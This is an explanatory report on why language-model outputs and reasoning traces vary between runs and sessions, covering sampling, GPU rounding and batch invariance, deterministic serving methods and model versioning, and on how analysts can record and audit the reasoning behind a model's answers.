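# Recording, auditing and reproducing AI reasoning across sessions in analytic work

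## What it means to audit or reproduce a model's reasoning

Analysts in intelligence, finance, auditing and scientific research now put questions to language models, which are programs that generate text in response to text. Many of these models write out pages of intermediate reasoning before they answer. Auditing that reasoning means having someone other than the analyst later examine how the model reached its answer and whether the evidence supports it. Reproducing it means running the work again and comparing the results. People often use words like "traceable" or "reproducible" to ask for both, although work can pass one test and fail the other.

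### How a language model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, short chunks that may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's documentation page *Advanced usage* gives the example of "ChatGPT is great!", which breaks into six tokens ("Chat", "G", "PT", " is", " great" and "!"). The page's rule of thumb for English is four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token.

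Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, appends it to the text and starts over. Engineers call the draw sampling, and Vassar College's *Large Language Models* (2025), a set of lecture slides, presents it as the basic way these models generate text. A setting called the temperature governs how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. With scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and temperature $T$, token $i$ has probability

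$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose only three words can come next: "probably" with a score of 2, "possibly" with 1 and "unlikely" with 0. At a temperature of $T=1$, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At $T=0.5$, the probability of "probably" rises to 0.87. At temperature zero, the software picks the word with the highest score instead of drawing one at random.

The draw uses a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same series of numbers whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. Suppose the generator produces 0.70. At $T=1$, numbers from 0 to 0.67 select "probably", so 0.70 selects "possibly", but at $T=0.5$ the same number selects "probably".

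Identical scores, settings and seed would always give identical text, but commercial services do not promise this. OpenAI offers "(mostly) deterministic" output to customers who fix the seed. Anthropic's *Glossary* warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero. The scores can shift slightly depending on how the provider's hardware groups requests and rounds numbers. Some models no longer use these settings. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a reseller, says that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ignores any temperature a customer sends.

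The context window is the text a model can draw on when it generates the next token. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that nearly everything in a request counts toward it: standing instructions, every message, documents, tool descriptions, tool results and the model's own output. Anthropic's largest windows hold a million tokens, though accuracy drops as they fill. Only the window's contents, the model and its settings affect the next token, so an auditor who wants to know what could have influenced an answer has to find out what was in the window.

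Some of that text is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which a model generates between receiving a question and giving its answer. The model produces the trace by the same token-by-token procedure, and the trace then stays in the context window and influences what the model writes next. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a typical trace as restating the question, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and dropping paths that fail. Anthropic's customers receive at most a summary of the trace, never the raw text.

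A tool call brings in information from outside the model. The model generates a structured request that names a tool, such as a search engine or a company register, and supplies arguments, such as search terms. It then pauses while other software runs the request, and resumes generating after the result is added to its context window.

### A shipping firm and the word "probably"

Analytic work produces a reasoned judgement from incomplete evidence, and other people must be able to check that judgement. Professional rules in several fields require this. In an invented example, an analyst asks a model on 3 March whether a sanctioned person (someone with whom the government forbids business) controls a certain shipping firm. The model reads 12 documents, makes 9 tool calls, writes 6,000 tokens of reasoning (about 4,500 words by OpenAI's estimate of words per token) and answers "probably". On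 10 June, a reviewer must establish how the model reached that answer.

A reviewer can check almost nothing from the answer alone. It doesn't show which of the 12 documents bear on ownership. If one of the nine calls returned nothing, it doesn't show whether the model took that as a sign that no link exists, when the search may have misspelled a name. It also doesn't show what "control" meant on 3 March. The word could mean a majority of the shares or the power to appoint the directors, and two competent analysts could agree on every fact about the firm and still disagree about which meaning to use. A reviewer who cannot see these choices can only take the word "probably" on trust or disregard it.

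*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) uses "session" for any bounded period in which someone or something calls on a model, and distinguishes two kinds of record. An interaction log holds what a person can observe, here the analyst's question, any documents pasted in with it, and the answer. A runtime trace holds what happened in between, chiefly the nine tool calls with their arguments and results. The paper compares such records to interview transcripts, which researchers keep because a human participant might answer the same question differently two months later.

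### Five demands that people confuse

Someone who wants the 3 March analysis to be "reproducible" could mean any of the following.

1. *A record exists.* Somebody kept the prompts, responses, tool calls with their results, settings and whatever reasoning the provider reveals.
2. *A reviewer can follow the record.* A person who was absent on 3 March can trace the way from the evidence to "probably".
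3. *The same tokens come out again.* This is bit-exact reproduction: all 6,000 tokens of reasoning and the answer, identical.
4. *Repeated runs reach the same judgement.* The wording and the path may differ. The share of cases in which the final judgement stays the same is the decision agreement.
5. *An independent analysis reaches the same judgement.* Another analyst, or a different model, takes up the question without having seen the first attempt.

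A reviewer may be unable to follow a model's reasoning even when a record of it exists. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents a tool that uses language models to look for hazards in engineered systems. The tool logs every model call with a timestamp, a token count and a hash of the prompt and of the response. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. It changes if any character of the text changes, and the text cannot be recovered from it. By default the tool stores only the hashes, not the texts, to keep sensitive material out of the log. A reviewer who has only the log therefore cannot read the prompts or responses, though anyone who kept them elsewhere can use the hashes to prove that they are the originals.

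*Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) allows a partial audit. Its published materials deliberately omit the raw prompts and responses, so a reader can recheck the counts and calculations but cannot replay an exchange, and the paper doesn't claim more. Under the same policy, the June reviewer could confirm that nine tool calls took place, but not what they returned.

Conversely, a reviewer can follow and judge a session that nobody can regenerate. *Stay traceable*, a guide for researchers from the publisher Frontiers, says the record must let someone else understand what happened, why, and what the researcher verified, but need not make the session exactly reproducible. That seems right for auditing. The guide's practical advice is weaker, because it tells researchers to have the model write the audit record at the end of the session, including its own version number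 "if known". That record is also sampled from the model, so it is as open to error as the answer it describes.

Bit-exact reproduction is hard because small chances of a mismatch compound over a long trace. If a fresh run with a new seed had a 99.9% chance of matching the original at each token, the chance of matching all 6,000 would be $0.999^{6000}$, or about 1 in 400. Real odds vary from token to token, and one early mismatch changes the context for everything after it, so long traces will hardly ever recur by luck. Fixing the seed helps where the provider allows it, but it repeats a single draw and so hides how much the output can vary. In the three-word example at $T=1$, a seed that yields 0.40 gives "probably" every time, and a reviewer who keeps rerunning it will never learn that a third of the draws give something else.

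Testing decision agreement therefore requires fresh draws, and the evidence so far suggests that agreement is often decent but never safe to assume. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six models to do a typical junior analyst's job. The models had to write code to merge 12 yearly files of government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, identify reappointments, compute reappointment rates for each department and year, fit a regression of the rate on the number of appointments, and plot it. Each model made ten attempts at every combination of two prompting styles and four temperature settings, for a total of 480 attempts.

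Runs with identical settings diverged, even at temperature zero. The estimated slopes differed in size and sign, and they fell into clusters. Cui and Alexander trace the clusters to choices in preparing the data, such as how to break ties when ordering records and what to do when a department's name is missing. Most runs still led to the same conclusion as the human analysis, that there was no statistically significant relationship, but a few could have led an analyst to the opposite conclusion. A reviewer who reran the work once would probably not have noticed a problem, so Cui and Alexander recommend running the analysis many times and examining the whole distribution of results. They tested one task on one dataset and did not let the models inspect and revise their work, so the rates they found may not carry over to a case like the shipping firm.

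Runs can also differ in the evidence they collect. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, examined 1,140 runs of 19 tasks on six models. The models mostly chose the same tools in the same order (a mean consistency score of 0.87) but varied more in the arguments they gave those tools (0.69). A rerun of the shipping question might query the same register at the same point but spell the owner's name differently. *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026) reports a similar result in physics. The system made 30 independent attempts to draw up a research plan from one input document, and the literature it retrieved varied, which may have contributed to the variety of the plans.

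Independent analyses by humans also diverge. Cui and Alexander cite a 2018 study by Silberzahn and colleagues in which 29 research teams analysed the same data on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. An easy way to approximate independent analyses with models is to put the same question to systems from several companies. The hazard tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* can do this, and it shows the engineer where the systems disagree instead of averaging their answers. The independence of such systems is debatable, particularly if they all query the same register.

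### Where the National Academies' definitions fit

The scientific terms "reproducibility" and "replicability" cover part of what it means to audit or reproduce a model's reasoning, but different fields use them in contradictory ways. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) offers definitions for all fields. Reproducibility means obtaining consistent results using the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability means obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same scientific question, each of which has collected its own data.

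Reproducibility in this sense covers both bit-exact reproduction and decision agreement, because "consistent" can be read strictly or loosely. The National Academies expect a second researcher to get exactly the same numbers in many cases, but allow an accepted range of variation for some questions. The definition doesn't set that range, so whoever compares the results must decide whether, for example, "possibly" in a rerun on 10 June is consistent with "probably" in the original.

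An independent analysis counts as replication only if the second analyst gathers new evidence. An analyst who works through the same 12 documents in a different way is doing neither replication, which requires new data, nor reproduction, which requires the same methods. The 29 teams that analysed the red-card data were in this position, and so is many a second opinion on an intelligence or credit judgement.

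The National Academies report recommends that researchers keep a record that a reviewer can follow. It should describe how they reached a result, including their decisions to leave data out, and preserve the intermediate results and outputs of any step that is non-deterministic and could not be reproduced even in principle. The report was written before analysts had chatbots, but a sampled reasoning trace closely fits its description of such a step.

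Poor records also make results hard to reproduce. According to the National Academies, several systematic efforts to reproduce computational results failed more than half the time, mainly for lack of detail about data, code and workflow. Baltes and colleagues cite a review of 85 software-engineering papers centred on language models, of which 18 used OpenAI's models and shared their materials. Only five of the 18 had materials complete enough to run, and none of those five could be fully reproduced.

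### Agreement and correctness

Suppose now that every rerun of the shipping question succeeds. The judgement may still be wrong.

A bit-exact rerun of a model repeats its mistakes. If the original run confused two people with the same surname, the rerun will too. The National Academies make the same point about ordinary software, noting that code with an undetected error gives the same wrong result each time.

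Agreement across fresh runs removes only the errors that vary from run to run. Say that the true answer is "no" and that the model nevertheless says "probably" 95% of the time. Ten runs will then agree unanimously about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$), on the wrong answer. Cui and Alexander's data contain a hint of this pattern. Many of the reappointment rates that the models computed equalled the human analyst's figures or came close, but the ones that missed were almost all too low. More runs would not cancel an error that leans one way. (Cui and Alexander are careful to call such results different, not wrong, since their instructions left room for more than one defensible method.)

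An independent analysis is a better check, because a second analyst may not share the first one's mistakes, but both may rely on the same source. The National Academies caution that a successful replication does not guarantee that the original result was correct, and that a single failed one does not conclusively refute it. If the shipping firm filed a false list of shareholders, the March session, ten reruns and an analyst at another agency who requests a fresh copy from the register would all rely on that list and answer "probably". A reviewer has the best chance of catching the error if they can open the record, see that the judgement rests on a single filing, and ask who submitted it.

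## Why the same question can produce different reasoning

Suppose the reviewer repeats the shipping question on 10 June with the same model, 12 documents, instructions and settings. Nobody has updated the model, and it has no memory of earlier sessions. The 6,000 tokens of reasoning can still differ for two reasons. First, the software deliberately draws tokens at random, though fixing the random seed removes this source of variation. Second, the scores used to draw each token shift slightly from run to run, mostly because the number of other people using the server changes.

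### How a seed fixes the draw

A seed is useful only if the same scores and the same seed always give the same token, whatever else the server is doing. The standard random-draw function in PyTorch, a widely used software library, fails this test when a server handles several requests together. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, describe how SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, gets around the problem by adding seeded noise to the scores. Statisticians call the technique the Gumbel-Max method. At each step, the software does the following:

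1. It computes from the seed a number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for every token $i$ in the vocabulary.
2. It converts each number into noise, $g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$.
3. It adds the noise to the token's score divided by the temperature, giving $z_i/T + g_i$.
4. It picks the token with the highest total.

The three words from before have scores of 2 ("probably"), 1 ("possibly") and 0 ("unlikely"). If the seed yields 0.40, 0.80 and 0.50, the noise is 0.09, 1.50 and 0.37. At $T=1$ the totals are 2.09, 2.50 and 0.37, so the software picks "possibly". At $T=0.5$ the scores double and the totals become 4.09, 3.50 and 0.37, so the software picks "probably".

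This selects each token with exactly the probability $p_i$ that the temperature formula assigns to it. The token with the highest total also has the smallest value of $(-\ln u_i)/e^{z_i/T}$. Since $-\ln u_i$ has an exponential distribution, this value can be treated as a random waiting time with rate $e^{z_i/T}$. The probability that token $i$ has the shortest waiting time is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the formula for $p_i$.

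The noise also has to stay with the request. Servers keep requests in numbered slots and move them around as others finish, so if the generator were tied to the slot, a request that moved would switch to another request's random numbers partway through. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore ties the generator to the request.

Once the seed has fixed the noise, the software picks the highest total, much as it picks the highest score at temperature zero. In both cases, if the top two candidates nearly tie, a tiny change in the scores can change the token.

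### Rounding and the order of addition

The scores change because models do their arithmetic in floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of significant digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, explains this with a format that keeps three significant digits. Adding 23.4 to 1,230 gives 1,253.4, which the format rounds to 1,250.

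When every step is rounded, the order of addition can change the total. For example, the true sum of 1,230, 4, 4 and 4 is 1,242. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, adding from left to right gives 1,230, because each 4 brings the total to 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230. Adding in pairs gives 1,240, because 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, 4 + 4 is 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

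Real models calculate with about as few digits. Many run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which has between two and three decimal digits of precision. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of 1.00012, which BF16 stores as 1.0. The 32-bit format, FP32, stores it with an error of about 0.00000004.

### How other users' traffic changes the order

A server processes many customers' requests in a batch because its graphics processors (GPUs) would otherwise be mostly idle. The batch size affects how a GPU divides the work. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a GPU that has two cores and must add up a row of four numbers for each request. If there is only one request, one core adds the first pair, the other adds the second pair, and the GPU combines the results. If there are four requests, both cores have enough to do, so each adds whole rows from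 left to right. With the four numbers above, a customer would get 1,240 on a quiet server and 1,230 on a busy one.

Batch invariance means that a request's numerical result does not depend on how many other requests the server processes with it. Thinking Machines argues that nearly all model services give varying output at temperature zero mainly because they lack this property. Server load changes from moment to moment, and customers can neither see nor control it.

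Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, compared a request's results across batches of different sizes and with different other requests in the batch, and found no effect from the other requests' text.

Traffic also affects how the server splits up a single request. A server reads a prompt many tokens at a time but generates its answer one token at a time. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that reading 100 tokens and then generating 50 groups the sums differently from reading all 150 at once. Servers also save intermediate results and reuse them when a later prompt starts with the same words, so the outcome can depend on what the server processed earlier. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) measured these effects in *Vosti* using vLLM, another open-source program for running models. With default settings and an 8-billion-parameter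 Llama model, the scores matched bit for bit in 177 of 296 comparisons between batches, 53 of 384 between reading and generating the same text, and 3 of 14 that involved reused results. A reviewer who pastes a recorded conversation into a new session will therefore usually get slightly different scores from the original, even on an idle server.

### Why the usual explanation is mostly wrong

Thinking Machines disputes the common explanation, which is that the differences come from the timing of GPU threads. In this account, a GPU runs thousands of threads at once, they finish in an unpredictable order, and each adds its result to a running total when it finishes. Thinking Machines quotes a version of this explanation from a preprint by Yuan and colleagues, which attributes the order of addition to thread scheduling.

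An operation called an atomic add does behave this way, but language models rarely use one when generating text. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. On this view, a server that received exactly the same set of requests again would produce the same output.

Cankaya's experiments support this. He ran Hugging Face Transformers and unmodified vLLM on several types of NVIDIA GPU without turning on any determinism options. Results repeated bit for bit as long as the GPU type, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work between GPUs stayed the same, even on different cards rented from different companies. The one exception was a group of compressed models whose kernels (the small programs that carry out GPU operations) did use atomic adds.

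*Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports another exception on NVIDIA's GH200 chip, where an immediate rerun matched the first run at only 30% of positions. The cause was one vendor-supplied routine for attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. Every position matched when the routine was disabled. Operators should therefore test repeatability on their own machines before relying on it.

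Because threads mostly don't race, Cankaya reckons that an operator who already knows the hardware and software needs to log only one more integer for each pass through the model, the batch size, to make the calculation repeatable for an audit. If threads did race, no record could let someone repeat it.

### From a rounding error to different text

Thinking Machines asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with up to 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, whose results don't depend on how many requests are processed together, all 1,000 answers were the same.

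Queens is part of New York City, so the first split changed the wording but not the facts. It also accounts for little of the variety, because at most 8 of the 80 versions can come from the smaller branch. The other 72 or more must have diverged from one another later. The experiment used one prompt and the model's non-reasoning mode, so it proves that the effect exists but provides little evidence of how often an analyst would encounter it.

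In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the two highest token scores at 2.6 million positions in the output of three small models. The median gap ranged from 4 to 19 across the models, which makes the top token at least 50 times as likely as the runner-up. But at about 1% of positions the gap was under 0.1, which makes the top token at most about 10% more likely. In BF16, switching GPU type changed the gap by a median of 0.06, enough to reverse the order of the top two tokens at many of those positions.

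Greater precision makes flips rarer but does not eliminate them. Cooper and colleagues found that below a gap of 0.1, the number of close calls falls roughly in proportion to the gap, so reducing rounding error tenfold reduces flips about tenfold.

Once one token differs between two runs, the texts soon diverge. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under normal traffic, with 512 tokens of output each. The two versions usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most had almost no matching stretch before the next one.

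A flip can also change the final answer. Xin and colleagues changed only the load on an SGLang server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 grade-school maths problems, or 2.5%.

### What Yuan and colleagues found in reasoning models

The longer a model reasons, the more chances it has to reach a point where two next tokens are almost equally likely. In their NeurIPS paper *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models and two ordinary ones, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran each model at temperature zero under 12 configurations, using every combination of two GPU types (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32).

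The largest differences appeared on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B running in BF16, accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations, and the length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. The paper's abstract understates these differences as "up to 9% variation" and 9,000 tokens. The best and worst accuracies must be at least 17 points apart for 12 values to have a standard deviation of 9.15 points. The ordinary model Qwen2.5-7B had standard deviations of 1.7 points and 211 tokens. Part of the gap in length comes from the test's token limits, which were 2,048 for ordinary models and 32,768 for reasoning models.

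With only thirty problems in the test, one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On a set of 500 maths problems, the same reasoning model produced diverging text on more than 90% of them, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 1 point. An analyst usually cares about one answer, though, and a steady average can hide individual answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

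Yuan and colleagues give an example of a model's next word changing between configurations. In one, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, and continued with "know". In another, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Four GPUs tended to produce more variation in these probabilities than two. Small batches produced more variation than large ones, which Yuan and colleagues call counter-intuitive.

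Precision made the biggest difference. In FP32, the standard deviation on AIME fell to nearly zero for all four models, and only 2.2% of the 500 maths problems produced diverging text. FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16, so Yuan and colleagues also built LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. With LayerCast, the text diverged on fewer than 3.4% of problems, and memory use was 34% lower than with full FP32. They didn't test models above 70 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

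### The odds for a long trace

Suppose that each token has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of coming out differently on a rerun. The chance that the whole 6,000-token trace from 3 March repeats exactly is then

$$0.9999^{6000} \approx 0.55.$$

At the same rate, a 600-token answer would repeat 94% of the time. The rate is illustrative and the independence is an assumption.

The assumption is clearly false in detail, since in the Feynman runs the first 102 tokens never changed and the 103rd changed 8 times in 1,000. Still, the formula works as a rough guide. Cooper and colleagues used it to predict the share of problems that would diverge, estimating the chance of a flip per token from the gaps and shifts they had measured. Compared with the actual share, their predictions were typically too high by a factor of about 1.5.

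Their data also suggest what a realistic flip rate might be. Changing only the make-up of the batch altered about 6% of one model's answers to grade-school maths problems. Those answers averaged roughly 290 tokens, which implies a rate near 2 flips in 10,000 tokens. At that rate, a 6,000-token trace would repeat about 30% of the time. When the GPU type changes, the measured gaps and shifts imply at least 2 flips in 1,000 tokens, and a 6,000-token trace would almost never repeat.

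### Batch-invariant kernels

The remedy is to write kernels that always add a request's numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. Operations that handle each number separately need no change. Thinking Machines identifies three operations that add numbers together.

*Normalisation* rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, using the sum of their squares. A batch-invariant kernel computes each token's whole sum on a single core. With few requests, some cores are idle, but the computation is so small that this hardly matters.

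*Matrix multiplication* takes up most of the computing time. Each number in the result is a sum of many products. A fast kernel splits this sum between cores when the batch is small, and may also switch to a hardware instruction that adds the products in a different order. The batch-invariant version uses one configuration for every batch size and never splits the sum. In Thinking Machines' test, it was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library.

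*Attention* is the hardest of the three, because it sums over all the earlier tokens. The order of that sum must stay the same regardless of how many requests are running or how the server has split this one. Thinking Machines first puts saved and new tokens into one consistent layout. It still has to split the sum, because a long text would otherwise take too long, so it fixes the size of the pieces. A fast kernel might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250, then use a different number of pieces under a different load. The batch-invariant kernel always cuts at multiples of 256, which gives three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

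Batch-invariant inference is slower. Thinking Machines generated 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each on one GPU with the smaller model Qwen3-8B. vLLM took 26 seconds with default settings, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 after improvements to the attention kernel.

Later measurements of the overhead of deterministic generation vary widely with the model, hardware and engine. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second on large jobs. Xin and colleagues, working with larger models spread over four GPUs, measured delays per token of 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal figure for the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the Chinese company DeepSeek, calls the overhead of its batch-invariant generation "negligible". DeepSeek designed the kernels for its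 own models and assessed the overhead itself.

### Support in vLLM and SGLang

vLLM users can turn on batch invariance with a single setting, and it also works with a seed at temperatures above zero. The feature supports recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still labels it beta and lists the models on which the developers have checked it, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models.

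That list is worth consulting. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang. On Llama 3.1 8B, which is on vLLM's list, vLLM's scores matched in every comparison. SGLang's did too with one attention kernel, but with another they matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between reading and generating. On Gemma 3 4B, which isn't on vLLM's list, both engines failed some comparisons of every kind. Qin and colleagues point out that such a mismatch need not be a bug, because a mode built to withstand changes in batch size may not be designed to guarantee more. Their own engine, Vosti, has machine-checked proofs that scheduling and reuse of saved results don't affect the scores, and it passed all 5,488 of their comparisons.

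### Cheaper methods

Batch-invariant kernels also slow down requests that don't need determinism, because all requests in a batch share the same kernels. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests on SGLang and only one needed determinism, the server's throughput dropped from 931 tokens per second to 415. Their alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens at full speed and then recomputes them in groups of fixed size, so that the order of addition is always the same. If the two versions match, the server releases the tokens. If they differ, it keeps everything up to the first mismatch, takes the recomputed token there and continues from that point. In the same test, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens per second. It would suit an organisation where only a few requests feed into work that will be audited.

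*MarginGate* (2026) recomputes only the tokens where the top candidates are close in score. If it were possible to identify in advance which tokens would flip, fewer than 2.4 repairs per answer would have been enough.

Other methods prevent the differences from arising. Zhao and colleagues' CoRun processes each prompt separately, then pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries so that fast kernels always add numbers in the same order. It processed 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. On a nearly empty server, the padding is mostly wasted work, and CoRun can be slower than vLLM's mode. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the differences arise because the engine switches between kernels as the load changes. Their method, Detent, fixes the choice of kernels before the server starts, which reduced the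 delay per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times normal.

### Different hardware and software

Nearly all of these methods assume the rerun uses the same kind of machine and the same software. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee does not cover other GPU designs, kernel versions, number formats or ways of dividing a model between GPUs. Thinking Machines gives a similar warning about GPU and PyTorch versions. Cankaya found that a minor update to NVIDIA's software changed nothing, while major updates shifted a model's internal values by 1% to 5%.

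Cooper and colleagues compared three NVIDIA GPU types at temperature zero. Depending on the model and the test, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least one pair of GPUs. NVIDIA's libraries use different kernels for each type, and the circuits that do most of the multiplication round differently from one generation to the next, in ways that NVIDIA doesn't document. Cooper and colleagues' system, ReproFuse, avoids those circuits and performs the matrix multiplications in FP32 in a fixed order. With ReproFuse, every output matched across the three GPUs in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, one problem differed because of an attention kernel that ReproFuse doesn't control. Whether the approach works across manufacturers is still an open problem.

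The same team found that a prompt can change even when the user believes it is fixed. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the model's instructions, so runs that continued past midnight used different prompts. This alone made up to 37.6% of outputs appear to depend on the hardware.

### What commercial services promise

Customers of a commercial service can't choose the kernels, the GPU type or the batch size. OpenAI's seed fixes the draw but not the scores, which is probably why the company's promise includes the word "mostly". Anthropic makes no such promise. So if the analyst used either service on 3 March, the reviewer has no guarantee of getting the same 6,000 tokens again. An analyst who needs that guarantee has to use a model with downloadable weights, run it in a deterministic mode, and keep the same type of GPU and the same software versions available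 until the review.

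## What changes between one session and the next

A model's output depends on three things:

$$\text{output} = f(\text{question},\ \text{session state},\ \text{random variation})$$

Random variation covers the token draws and the small rounding differences caused by server traffic. The session state is everything else that can affect the answer, apart from the question. If the reviewer asks the shipping question again on 10 June and gets "unlikely" instead of "probably", random variation alone might explain the difference, but the model, its instructions or the company register may also have changed since 3 March. To rule that out, the reviewer has to know the session state on both dates.

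How much anyone knows about the state depends largely on how the analyst accessed the model. A developer who sends requests through an API (an interface for other software) writes the standing instructions, or system prompt, and chooses many of the settings. Someone who uses a chat product leaves those choices to the company that runs it. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, lists the model version, system prompt, routing and retrieval among the things a chat provider chooses and may change without notice.

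| Part of the session state | Who controls it | Can the user see it? | Can the user fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The provider; the user picks a name | Only the name | Yes, with a dated version, until the provider retires it; indefinitely with downloaded weights |
| Serving software, number format, hardware | Whoever runs the servers | Rarely | Only on the user's own servers |
| Routing and reasoning effort | The provider in chat products; API users can often set the effort | Partly | Effort often, routing rarely |
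| System prompt | The product's maker, or the developer who uses the API | Only if the maker publishes it | Through the API; otherwise the user can note the published version |
| Stored memory about the user | The user and the provider | Partly | Yes, by switching it off or using a temporary chat |
| Earlier turns | The user, though software may trim them | The messages yes, the trimming often not | Partly, by starting a fresh session |
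| Search results and live databases | Outside parties | If the product displays them | No, but the user can save copies |
| Tool versions | Whoever runs the tool | Sometimes | On the user's own machines; otherwise the user can only note them |
| Date | Nobody | Yes | Only the date given in the prompt, if the user controls it |

### What a model's name guarantees

Providers offer a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, under two kinds of name. The provider can redirect an alias such as "gpt-5" to newer weights, while a dated snapshot such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07" should always refer to the same ones. An analyst who records only the alias may be unable to tell later which weights produced an answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 through an alias twice, two months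 apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests.

A snapshot is much safer, but some reports describe changes even under a dated name. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment using the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as an evaluator. In May 2026, the score for the effect under study averaged 1.18 over eight repetitions. In June, the same protocol gave exactly zero all eight times. The paper calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation. It reports a check of the protocol and the model identifier, but a fault in the experiment's own software could also produce eight results of exactly zero.

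*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) offers weaker evidence. A database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which the paper takes as a hint of silent infrastructure changes. Random sampling would explain a single failure just as well. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, also reports drift under an unchanged identifier, and counts the request date as part of the system under measurement. That seems a sensible precaution whatever the cause of the drift, since the date is easy to record.

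### Retirement

A snapshot is useful only while the provider keeps it running. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants, such as its deep-research models. Previews may get as little as two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. In the company's list of shutdowns for late 2026, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 have only three months' notice.

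The dates on that list imply that snapshots are available only for a short time. OpenAI will shut down gpt-5.4-nano-2026-03-17 about a year after the date in its name, and the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o after nearly two and a half years. A reviewer who opened a file three years later would find neither on the standard service. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. It also publishes shutdown dates in machine-readable form, so an organisation could automatically flag analyses whose model is about to be shut down.

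The replacement OpenAI recommends for a retired model can also change. A reply in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quoted OpenAI's list, which then gave gpt-5.5 as the replacement for the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5. The list now gives gpt-6.1-sol.

A model's successor differs from it more than the name suggests, so a reviewer who has to use the successor is getting a second opinion from a different model. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive generations of open chat models on tests of trustworthiness. Across 40 comparisons, the score changed by an average of 8 percentage points, and nearly half of the changes were for the worse.

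### The same weights on different servers

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, lets anyone download the weights of its Kimi K2 models, so many companies host them. The models do not behave the same on every host. Moonshot AI says in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that users kept reporting odd benchmark scores, and that many of these cases came from wrong sampling settings. It then compared its own service with various hosts and found "widespread" differences.

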